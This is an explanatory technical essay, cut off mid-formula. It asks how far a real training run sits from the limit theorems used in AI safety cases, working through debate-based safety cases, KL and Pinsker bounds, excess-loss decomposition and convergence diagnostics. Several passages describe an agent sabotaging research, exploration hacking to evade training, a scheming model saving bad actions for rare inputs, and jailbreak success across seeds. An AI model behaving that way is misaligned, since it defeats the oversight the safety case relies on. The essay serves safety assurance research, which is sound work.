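# Checking empirically whether a training run is close enough to its theoretical limit

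## What a limit theorem promises and what it leaves to be shown

Developers train modern AI systems by having a computer adjust a model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the model scores well on some measured task. They don't write down the resulting behaviour in advance and can't test it on every input the system will receive in use, so some researchers try to prove things about the training process itself. A *limit theorem* is a proof that a training process has a stated property once some resource (training steps, data or model size) grows without bound, or once training reaches an optimum.

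Real training runs stop before the limit, when the budget or the data runs out, and the resulting model is at some unknown distance from the one in the theorem. To apply the theorem to that model, someone has to show how large the distance is and that it is small enough.

The problem is most acute in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. An *asymptotic guarantee* is a limit theorem used in a safety case to show that, with enough resources, the trained system meets a specification. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out this approach in a research agenda in May 2025. Its alignment team worried that experiments on current models are too weak a basis for trusting much stronger ones, and that full formal verification may be out of reach. Asymptotic guarantees are a middle option between the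 two. The team counted the quality of human data, training time and network capacity among the resources, and planned from the start to pair the proofs with separate evidence that training converges.

A lot depends on that separate evidence. Resolution, a nonprofit that several of the same researchers helped to found in 2026, acknowledges that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms (methods that learn from reward) but not for neural networks. It plans to make assumptions about training rather than prove the guarantees for neural networks. It then plans to prove safety from those assumptions and push real training as close to them as it can.

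### Loss, and what it measures

A training run repeats one small step many times. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates a *loss* (a number that is higher when the predictions are worse), and shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The optimizer is the procedure that chooses the shifts.

The training-set loss is the average loss over the examples the developer has. The expected loss is the average over all possible examples, weighted by how often each occurs. A developer can calculate the training-set loss exactly but can only estimate the expected loss, usually from *held-out data*, which are examples the optimizer never uses.

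For models that output probabilities, the usual loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a bus will be late. If the bus is late, the loss is −log₂ 0.7, or 0.515 bits. If the bus is on time, the loss is −log₂ 0.3, or 1.737 bits. Logarithms to base 2 give *bits* and natural logarithms give *nats*; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

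Now suppose that buses on route A are late nine times in ten. On that route the model averages 0.637 bits. A perfect forecaster, who gave lateness exactly 0.9, would average 0.469 bits, and nobody could do better, because the buses themselves are unpredictable. That floor is the *irreducible loss*. The remaining 0.168 bits are the *KL divergence* of the model's probabilities from the true ones. With p for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the formula is

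KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The same arithmetic works for any true distribution: expected cross-entropy is the irreducible loss plus the average KL divergence. So a model's *excess loss*, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest that any predictor could reach, is also a measure of how far its probabilities are from the truth.

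### A safety case that needs its training run to have converged

The most detailed attempt to build a safety case around a limit theorem is hypothetical. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developer resets everything. The safety case addresses the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by writing a paper with false results.

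The developer trains this agent by *debate*. Two AI players argue over the answer to a question, and a human, or a model imitating one, judges the argument and so determines their rewards. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a prover breaks its answer into subclaims, an estimator assigns a probability to each, and the prover picks one subclaim to argue about further. The game is meant to make honesty the best strategy for both players. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In an *approximate* equilibrium, neither can gain more than a small amount this way.

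The safety case then has four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate under a slightly higher ceiling.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this particular setting.

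For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much damage as it could, since the developer has no good way to find out which errors the judges miss. They then argue that effective sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can take between resets.

Claim 2 is the limit theorem. Its proof was still forthcoming when the sketch appeared, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later supplied it. According to the theorem, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium of the game in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator replies, where ε is an error tolerance fixed in advance. The theorem requires that the prover's side be capable of answering the subclaims that come up, and that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in their probabilities.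 In an earlier preprint, the definition of the second condition caused an error in the main theorem that no measurement of a training run would have caught. The version of July 2026 corrects the definition.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both papers, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that nobody could yet write down a proof, even in a toy setting, that this family of methods keeps working up to superintelligence. His view is more pessimistic than one would expect from the theorem alone, presumably in part because of the theorem's conditions.

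Even if the theorem is right and its conditions hold, Claim 1, which concerns one actual training run, still has to be shown. Buhl and colleagues divide it into three subclaims.

*Efficient players exist.* Some pair of models of realistic size must be able to play the equilibrium, because an equilibrium that only a computer of unlimited power could play would be no help. The evidence would be another proof, showing that the estimator needs only modestly more computation than the prover (a polynomial factor).

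*Training has converged.* The run must have settled at a local equilibrium, where neither player can do better by slightly changing its own weights. The proposed evidence is diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look at least roughly reasonable.

*The local equilibrium is an approximate global one.* That is, no large change of policy would help much either. This subclaim has the least support. Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can find equilibria quickly in games small enough to write out as a table, but they concede that debate is not such a game. They think the most likely failure is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training never reinforces them. They describe that ranking as "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. Ruling out exploration hacking would require an exploration guarantee,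 their term for evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward, and they do not know how to get one.

Diminishing returns are also limited evidence that a run has converged to the equilibrium in the theorem, because returns diminish just as much when the run settles at a bad local equilibrium or a player has stopped exploring. Looking over the outputs helps only where a person can recognize a bad one, and debate was used because people often cannot. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a later list of research problems, includes the open question of whether theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

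Other limit theorems concern beliefs rather than games. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a system with a list of candidate theories of the world and a *posterior*, the probability of each theory after updating on the data. If the data are independent draws from one fixed source, and the true theory started with a nonzero probability, the posterior concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate. After some number N of observations, a guardrail can then use a cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and the true probability of harm will be no higher than that theory's estimate. The proof shows that N exists but does not give its size. A variant for data that are not independent holds at every moment with a chosen confidence, but the setting it needs depends on the true theory's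 starting probability, which nobody knows. If the true theory is missing from the list, the harm bound no longer holds. A forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that checking for this amounts to checking the whole world model. In practice a neural network would also have to approximate the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of its errors as an open problem. The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), makes the posterior the target of training, so how closely a trained network matches it becomes a question of optimization. The paper puts corrections for finite data and finite computation out of scope.

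### Three ways to fall short

"How far from the limit?" is really several questions, because a run can fall short for different reasons. Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separated them by comparing four predictors. The *ideal* predictor has the lowest expected loss that any predictor could have. The *best in class* has the lowest expected loss that the chosen kind of model can reach with any setting of its weights. The *best fit* is the setting with the lowest loss on the training set. The *trained* model is whatever the optimizer returned. Writing L for expected loss, the excess loss of the trained model is

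L(trained) − L(ideal) = [L(best in class) − L(ideal)] + [L(best fit) − L(best in class)] + [L(trained) − L(best fit)].

The terms in brackets are, in order, the *capacity gap*, the *estimation gap* and the *optimization gap*. (Bottou and Bousquet call them approximation, estimation and optimization errors, and average each over the random draw of the training set.)

In a small example, a model predicts whether a bus will be late. Route A buses are late 90% of the time, route B buses are late 50% of the time, and the routes are equally busy. The model has a single weight, the probability of lateness it assigns to every bus, so it cannot take the route into account. The training set has twenty trips, twelve of them late. The optimizer starts the weight at 0.5 and stops at 0.55.

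| Predictor | Probability given to "late" | Expected loss (bits) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.9 on A, 0.5 on B | 0.734 | – |
| Best in class | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.147 (capacity gap) |
| Best fit | 0.6 | 0.912 | 0.031 (estimation gap) |
| Trained | 0.55 | 0.949 | 0.037 (optimization gap) |

The excess loss is 0.215 bits, and each part of it needs a different remedy. A larger model that takes the route as an input would close the capacity gap. More trips would move the best fit from 0.6 towards 0.7 and close the estimation gap. More optimizer steps would raise the weight from 0.55 to 0.6 and close the optimization gap, without changing the other two.

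These remedies interfere with each other. A larger model can fit more of the chance patterns in its training set, so the estimation gap tends to grow as the capacity gap shrinks, and both larger models and larger training sets make optimization slower. Bottou and Bousquet found that when computing time is scarce, a developer can often do better by optimizing less precisely and using the time saved to train on more examples. A limit theorem that assumes the optimizer has converged therefore describes a run that a developer with limited computing time has reason to avoid.

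The optimization gap can be negative. If sixteen of the twenty trips had been late, the best fit to them would have been 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.922 bits. An optimizer that happened to stop short at 0.7, the best value in the class, would have had an expected loss 0.041 bits lower.

Debate does not fit this scheme exactly, because a player's score depends on its opponent and there is no fixed loss to minimize. The scheme is still useful for checking the sketch. Whether efficient players exist is a question of capacity. Convergence and whether the local equilibrium is global are questions of optimization. The sketch has no subclaim that the players trained on enough questions, even though the theorem's error rate is an average over a whole distribution of questions and the developer will have sampled only some of them.

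The training-set loss alone is not enough to measure any of the three gaps. In the table's example, it is 0.978 bits. To estimate the optimization gap from it, the developer would also need the lowest attainable training-set loss, which is 0.971 bits here but which nobody can calculate for a large neural network. Even then, the difference of 0.007 bits is only a fifth of the true optimization gap, because that gap is measured on future buses, not on the twenty trips in the file. The training-set loss does not show the estimation gap either, because it is computed on the same trips that were used to choose the weight. In the sample with sixteen late trips, the best fit has a training-set loss of 0.722 bits, lower than the 0.734 that a perfect forecaster would average, but it does much worse than a perfect forecaster on new buses. Measuring the capacity gap requires the irreducible loss, which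 depends on how unpredictable the buses are and is not in the training log.

Held-out data solve part of this problem. With enough fresh trips, the developer would get an estimate close to 0.949 bits, the model's real expected loss. But that figure is the sum of the irreducible loss and all three gaps, so the developer cannot tell from it whether buses are that hard to predict or whether a better model, more trips or a longer run would have brought the loss down to 0.734.

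## How small a gap must be before it limits behaviour

Even if the developer knew a model's excess loss exactly, a safety case would still need a claim about behaviour, such as "the agent sabotages at most one task in ten thousand". Such a claim can be derived from the excess loss with short, well-established mathematics. The maximum excess loss that supports the claim ranges from about a hundredth of a nat to less than a trillionth of a nat, depending on what the developer wants to rule out.

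### From a loss to the probability of an act

Write δ for the excess loss in nats, p for the ideal predictor's probabilities and q for the model's. Then δ is the average of KL(p‖q) over the inputs. The *total variation distance* between p and q is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If it is 0.07, no act is more than seven percentage points likelier from the model than from the ideal predictor, whichever act one picks. *Pinsker's inequality* limits this distance on each input:

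TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2).

The inequality still holds after averaging over inputs, because the average of the square roots of several numbers is never more than the square root of their average. So the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2).

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the distance for a single token is at most √0.005, or about 0.07. That might be tolerable, but an action rarely consists of a single token. The divergences add up over a whole response, with each one averaged over the openings that the ideal predictor would have written. A response of 100 tokens therefore has a divergence of 1 nat, so the distance is at most √0.5, or about 0.71, which is nearly useless as a bound. At 200 tokens the bound reaches 1, which is the largest distance possible, so it no longer rules out any behaviour.

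*Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives the same growth for n independent draws. It also gives a second limit, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, √(1 − e^(−KL)), which never reaches 1. The second limit is not much help. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it is tighter than the first only when the KL divergence is above 1.594 nats, where both limits already exceed 0.89.

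The divergence itself does grow with response length. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of single-weight models in which, whatever the learning rule, some data distribution leaves a divergence of at least H/(4n) with probability at least a quarter, where H is the length of a response in tokens and n is the number of training responses. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the final divergence also grew in proportion to length. The models' ability to find a correct answer in repeated tries was much better than the divergence suggested, so the limit is probably too pessimistic for ordinary performance. A safety case cannot rely on this, because a model with the same divergence could put all of its error into the worst available action.

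Real models seem to be a long way from such small divergences. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The finished models differed by about 0.1 bits (0.07 nats) per byte of text. The test texts averaged 972 bytes, so the difference was roughly 67 nats per text. This is the distance between two models, not their distance from the ideal, but it is hard to see how both could be within a fraction of a nat of the same ideal. The paper also found that storing a model's weights at lower precision (8 bits), a common way to make it cheaper to run, moved the model by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, so a developer who measures the gap before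 that step is measuring a different model from the one users get.

### Acts the ideal system never performs

Pinsker's inequality covers every possible event, including things the ideal system does half the time. A safety case is mostly about acts that the ideal system never or almost never performs, and a much tighter limit applies to those.

To derive it, sort all possible responses into two groups, those that contain the forbidden act and those that do not. Merging outcomes in this way can only lower the KL divergence. (*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to prove a refined version of Pinsker's inequality.) Let a be the ideal system's rate of the act and b the model's. Then

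a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≤ δ.

The left-hand side is the *binary KL divergence*. It is convex, so a and b can be average rates over all inputs. From here on, δ is the excess loss of a whole response, summed over its tokens.

If the ideal system never performs the act, a is zero and the first term disappears. What remains is −ln(1 − b) ≤ δ, or

b ≤ 1 − e^(−δ),

which for small δ is almost δ itself. To hold the forbidden act to one response in a million, the developer needs an excess loss of about 0.000001 nats per response. For responses of 100 tokens, that is 0.00000001 nats per token, a million times smaller than the 0.01 in the earlier example.

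A better proof could not relax this requirement, because a model could copy the ideal system perfectly except for performing the forbidden act in a random fraction b of its responses. Each acceptable response would then be (1 − b) times as likely as under the ideal system, and the excess loss would be exactly −ln(1 − b). If the model sabotaged one response in a million, its excess loss would be about a millionth of a nat.

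A gap that small would be hard to detect by measuring the loss. If the loss varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the developer would have to average the loss across a trillion held-out responses to reduce the standard error to a millionth of a nat. Counting forbidden acts, where possible, takes far fewer responses. If about three million responses contain none, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The reason to use the loss anyway is that people often cannot recognize a forbidden act when they see it.

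Sometimes the ideal system also shows the behaviour at a small rate, because even the best predictor makes some mistakes. If that rate is a = 0.001 and the gap is δ = 0.01, the developer has to solve the inequality numerically for b, the model's rate. At b = 0.0135 the two terms are −0.0026 and 0.0126, which add up to the permitted 0.01, so the model's rate is at most about 0.0135. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound of 0.072.

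| Ideal system's rate | Highest model rate, δ = 0.01 | Same, by Pinsker's inequality | Highest model rate, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.632 |
| 0.001 | 0.0135 | 0.072 | 0.635 |
| 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.764 |
| 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.965 |

The binary limit improves on Pinsker's by a factor of seven for acts the ideal system never performs, and hardly at all for acts it performs half the time. With a whole nat of excess loss, neither is worth much. (In reinforcement learning the divergence usually runs in the other direction, KL(q‖p), and limits different things.)

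How low the rate of bad actions must be depends on the deployment. In the debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues write Z for the smallest number of individually bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome. If the agent takes n actions between resets and a fraction ε of them are bad on average, the expected number of bad actions is nε. By Markov's inequality, the chance of Z or more is at most nε/Z, even if the errors are coordinated. With 1,000 actions, Z = 10 and a tolerable risk of 1%, ε must be at most 0.0001. For an agent trained to imitate an ideal that never acts badly, this means δ must be no more than about 0.0001 nats per action, and lower still if the error budget has to cover other items. If a single bad action could cause an unacceptable outcome, the requirement is ten times stricter. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such high-stakes settings.

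### From training loss to wrong answers

So far, the model has drawn its responses at random from q. Developers often use the model's most likely answer instead, and care how often it is wrong. Minimizing errors directly is usually intractable, so they train on a smoother loss, called a *surrogate*. A *surrogate regret bound* converts the excess surrogate loss into a limit on excess errors, which are those beyond what the best possible rule would make.

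For yes-or-no questions and cross-entropy, Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, proved that the excess error rate is at most √(2δ). Let η be the true probability of "yes" on some input. Choosing the less likely answer adds |2η − 1| to the error rate on that input. The model makes that choice only if its own probability of "yes" is on the other side of 1/2 from η, so the two probabilities differ by at least |η − 1/2|. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence between them is then at least 2(η − 1/2)². The added error rate on that input is therefore at most √(2·KL), and averaging over inputs gives √(2δ).

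An excess loss of 0.01 nats therefore allows up to 14 percentage points of extra errors. Lowering that limit to one extra error per million answers requires an excess loss of at most 0.0000000000005 nats, half a trillionth. A better proof could not remove the square root, because a model can almost exactly reach the bound. If "yes" has a true probability of 0.55 and the model gives it just under 0.5, so it answers "no", its excess loss is only 0.005 nats, but it makes ten percentage points more errors than necessary.

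The bound can also be very loose, so although a small excess loss limits bad behaviour, a large one is not evidence of it. The trained model in the bus example has an excess loss of 0.149 nats (0.215 bits), for which Zhang's bound allows 55 percentage points of extra errors. The model makes no extra errors, because both it and the ideal forecaster can bet on "late" every time and be wrong on 30% of trips. Zhang's more extreme example is a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 1 is nearly perfect for most purposes, but the first tail gives it an infinite loss, so with enough tosses a model that gives heads a probability of 0.1 will have a lower cross-entropy.

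Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, generalized the result. For any non-negative loss that depends on how firmly the model favours the correct answer, they showed how to compute a function ψ such that

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss,

and proved that no larger function works for every problem. For the hinge loss, an older loss made of two straight lines, ψ(θ) is simply θ, so one unit of excess loss permits at most one unit of excess error. They also identified the losses for which any such guarantee is possible. The condition is that being forced to the wrong answer must always raise the lowest loss a model can reach. Some reasonable-looking losses fail it. In one of their examples the loss is strictly convex and always falls as the model gets more confident in the right answer, but whenever "yes" has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, the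 best score is exactly zero, which favours neither answer. A run could reach the exact optimum of that loss and still not know which answer is likelier.

Bartlett and colleagues also showed that the bound tightens when few cases have nearly even odds. If the right answer always has a true probability of at least 0.9, their proof applied to cross-entropy gives an excess error of at most about 2.2δ. A gap of 0.01 nats then allows about two percentage points of extra errors, compared with 14 under Zhang's general bound. Cross-entropy is therefore a weak check on behaviour where the ideal predictor is close to 50/50 and a much stronger one where it is nearly certain, which fits with the limit on forbidden acts.

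For questions without that certainty, the square root comes from the choice of loss. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that the rate is exactly a square root for a broad family of smooth losses, including the form of cross-entropy that neural networks use. Researchers long believed that smoothness, which makes training easier, always brought this slower rate with it. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs a smooth loss that avoids it, and Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, built a more explicit one by joining a straight middle section to smooth ends. With their loss, the excess error on yes-or-no questions is at most the excess loss, given a flexible enough model class. They tested it on image classification and on tagging words in sentences. A developer who wants a guarantee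 about errors might do better to change the loss than to push cross-entropy down to a trillionth of a nat, though nobody seems to have tried this on a large language model.

### What an average leaves out

Every limit above applies only on average, over the same inputs used to compute δ. If one kind of input makes up a fraction f of these, the divergence on that kind can be as high as δ/f. A model that performs a forbidden act 99% of the time on some inputs has a divergence of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, on those inputs. With an overall excess loss of 0.01 nats per response, it could behave that way on one prompt in 460. The limits do not restrict the model's behaviour at all on inputs whose share is zero.

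If the divergence is concentrated on a few inputs, attackers will look for those inputs, and a scheming model might save its bad actions for them. A developer has some protection if they can show that no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the measurement, because the average divergence then grows at most k-fold. No such k exists for a prompt that someone invented after training, so this bound doesn't cover it.

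In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, the divergence from the ideal, which is an average, fell throughout training, but over some stretches the model gave far too little probability to a growing share of good responses. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best at finding a correct answer when given many tries.

Rare words show a related effect. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters from five seeds each and measured how much the seeds' predictions differed. Cross-entropy fell steadily, but between about step 256 and step 2,000 the predictions diverged sharply, and afterwards only the larger models converged again to any great extent. On infrequent tokens, the finished models disagreed more than they had before training, partly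 because untrained models all give nearly uniform predictions and so agree. Average loss can therefore fall while runs still make different predictions for rare tokens.

*PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the runs that Fehlauer and colleagues used, reports that training dynamics were highly consistent from seed to seed across 50 runs, apart from a few outliers. This is compatible with Fehlauer and colleagues' finding, because *PolyPythias* looked at task performance, internal representations and the phases of training, and runs can match on all of these but still differ in their predictions for particular tokens.

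The disagreement is called *underspecification* because the training data and the loss do not determine which of many equally good models a run will produce. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) showed that runs differing only in their seed can reach nearly the same accuracy but differ in individual predictions and measured biases. These differences can be large on inputs unlike the training data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to medical imaging, where variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model is better than another.

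The most direct evidence on safety training comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They took 25 sets of pretraining data and, for each, three models of a billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, then sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of about 3,200 *jailbreaks*, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a trick. Two copies of the same pretrained model failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models with different pretraining seeds, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the pretraining data also differed. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the new models agreed with the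 original barely more than models with different seeds did, apparently because small differences in hardware and rounding were enough to change the course of training.

These models are small, and the prompts that work best mostly carry over between them. The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another pretraining run only about 7% less often. But the best attack template for one model was also the best for the other in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Runs with the same data, settings and length presumably end at very similar losses, so a developer could not have used the loss to predict which attacks would succeed.

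Disagreement between runs gives a lower limit on the gap. If two models comply with a prompt at rates that differ by 0.4, at least one of them is 0.2 or more from any ideal they share. A second pretraining run can therefore reveal a large gap on inputs that barely affect the average loss. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have the same error. Repeating only the safety training would reveal little, since copies of one pretrained model fail on nearly the same prompts.

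## Flat loss curves and small gradients as signs of convergence

A developer may need the excess loss to be below a millionth of a nat, but the training log does not record excess loss. It records quantities that take little compute to measure during a run, such as the loss on recent batches and the size of the gradient, and developers use these to judge whether a run has finished. Each is a *diagnostic*, a measurement that suggests how near a run is to its limit without proving it. The diminishing returns cited in the debate safety case are one such diagnostic.

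### A loss curve that has levelled off

A loss curve looks flat when the optimizer has found the best weights available, but also when the loss is still falling slowly. Suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of steps, and this excess is 0.5 nats when the run ends. Over the last 1% of the run, the loss falls by only 0.0005 nats, which random variation between batches would easily hide. Doubling the length of the run would remove about 0.03 nats of the excess, leaving about 0.47.

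Long training tends to flatten the loss curve whether or not it has gone well. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves for a broad class of networks that the average change in loss per step shrinks towards zero, roughly as 1/√n. Intuitively, a loss that stays within fixed bounds cannot keep falling at the same rate. The proof does not limit how high the loss can be when it settles.

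Sometimes a flat loss curve means that training has broken. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this in looped language models, which pass a text through the same block of layers several times. It compares designs that differ in where each layer rescales its signals. In two of them the loss levelled off early, while the others kept improving. In those two, the first 23 layers of the 24-layer block received gradients 5 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than the last layer did, so the block was learning almost as if it had a single layer. A developer who had tried only one of the two stalled designs would have seen a flat loss and tiny gradients in nearly every layer, even though an almost identical model could do much better.

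### The size of the gradient

The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and its *norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. At a *stationary point*, every slope is zero. A point is *ε-stationary* if the gradient norm there is at most ε. Many convergence theorems guarantee only an ε-stationary point, because finding the lowest point of an arbitrary loss surface is intractable.

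Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026) proved one of the most general of these theorems in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*. It covers fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, trained with Adam (the usual optimizer for language models) or any of ten other methods. If the weights stay bounded, the steps shrink at a suitable rate, and the optimizer computes exact gradients over all the training data, the weights converge to a stationary point. The theorem gives a rate of convergence, but with an unspecified constant. The stationary point may also be a *saddle point*, from which the loss still falls in some directions, rather than a minimum.

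If real runs behaved this way, the gradient norm would fall towards zero. Zhang and colleagues checked this on ResNet-101, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They divided the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each optimizer step, by ten every 30 epochs (passes through the data). Between cuts the loss settled, but the gradient norm stayed roughly the same. They then held the learning rate constant and extended one run from 90 epochs to 300. The loss made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient still did not vanish. A language model, Transformer-XL, behaved similarly. The exception was the small image collection CIFAR-10, where the network fitted its training data almost perfectly and the gradient did go to zero.

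*Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) reports a similar split. The experiments trained a smaller ResNet on both image collections, and two early language models, BERT (110 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), for a million steps each. The gradient was computed over the full training set for images and over 100,000 examples for text. With the optimizers that worked well, the gradient norm fell on CIFAR-10 and BERT. It hardly fell on GPT-2 and rose on ImageNet, although the loss was improving on both.

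*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) explains part of this. When a 120-million-parameter language model was trained on 200 billion tokens, its gradient norm more than doubled late in the run. The increase comes from *normalization layers*, which rescale their inputs. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer leaves the model's predictions unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to those weights. The gradient norm therefore depends partly on the scale of these weights, which doesn't affect the predictions.

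Two forces set that scale. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and the gradient steps push the weights outward again. Write θ for the weights of one layer, g for their gradient, η for the learning rate and κ for the strength of the weight decay. Because rescaling θ does not change the loss, g is at right angles to θ, and each step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length of θ. Weight decay removes about 2κη‖θ‖². The two balance when

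‖g‖ / ‖θ‖ = √(2κ/η).

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter therefore doubles the ratio. Most training schedules bring the learning rate close to zero at the end, which raises the gradient norm regardless of how close the run is to a minimum. To counter this, Defazio reduced the weight decay in step with the learning rate, which removed most of the rise and also lowered the loss.

The gradient norm behaves differently in other recent runs. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, the norm was stable while the learning rate was constant, then fell during the final decay. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two runs of a one-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, one of them with a normalized output layer. The run with the normalized layer had a higher gradient norm and better benchmark scores throughout. Neither the level of the norm nor its trend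 reliably indicates which run is closer to its limit. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) uses the norm more modestly, treating continued growth or repeated spikes as a warning of instability.

The logged gradient norm is also inflated because it comes from one batch. On average, its square equals the square of the true norm plus the variance of the gradient noise, and this variance shrinks as the batch grows. For one set of weights, Zhang and colleagues measured a norm of 2.68 with a few hundred images and 0.70 with about 160,000.

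The loss can be far above its minimum even when the gradient norm is very small and measured exactly. In a valley with curvature h, a point where the slope is g has a loss g²/(2h) above the minimum. If g is 0.001 and h is 0.000001, the gap is half a nat. A small gradient can be used to prove a bound on the gap only if the curvature is known to be nowhere too low.

### Steps too large to settle

If the optimizer's steps are too big for the valley it is in, the loss can stop falling while the gradient stays large. In a valley with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, this factor is below −1, so each step crosses the valley and lands further up the other side.

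In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) illustrate this with the loss 20θ₁² + θ₂², whose steepest curvature is 40. With a learning rate η of 2/41, each step multiplies θ₁ by about −0.95 and the run converges, but with 2/39 the factor is about −1.05 and the run diverges. They also prove, under mild technical conditions, that from almost any starting point gradient descent cannot converge to a stationary point whose *sharpness* (largest curvature) exceeds 2/η.

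Neural network training seldom diverges, because the loss surface tends to become less steep away from the minimum. When Ahn and colleagues flattened the outer slopes of their example, the learning rate of 2/39 no longer made the run diverge. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, gradient descent ends up jumping between a few points forever. The loss averaged over time settles but the gradient never vanishes, which is called *unstable convergence*.

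According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), researchers found in 2021 that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η and then stays there, while the loss oscillates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this regime the *edge of stability*, and it seems to be normal during training.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the edge of stability at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic with the same slopes and curvatures, cancelled any negative curvature, and simulated training at a range of learning rates. The lowest rate at which the simulation diverged was often close to the run's actual rate. Runs with low learning rates or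 small batches were not at the edge.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They varied both the batch size and the learning rate in simulations of a 150-million-parameter model and found the model at the edge with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024. Gradient noise set the limit when batches were small. On either account, a run at the edge has not settled at a minimum of the loss.

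Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature in language-model pretraining at every model size and setting they tried. A point with negative curvature cannot be a local minimum, because the loss falls in at least one direction even if the gradient is zero. Theorems about local minima therefore do not apply to such a checkpoint. The negative curvature was small, less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature after the early phase of training, and it does not show how much further the loss could fall.

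### Statistical tests for having stopped

*Stochastic gradient descent* computes each step from a random batch. On a convex loss, which has a single valley, its behaviour at a fixed learning rate is well understood. Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from a classical bound on the expected squared distance from the optimum after n steps:

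(1 − ημ)ⁿ D₀ + 2ησ²/μ.

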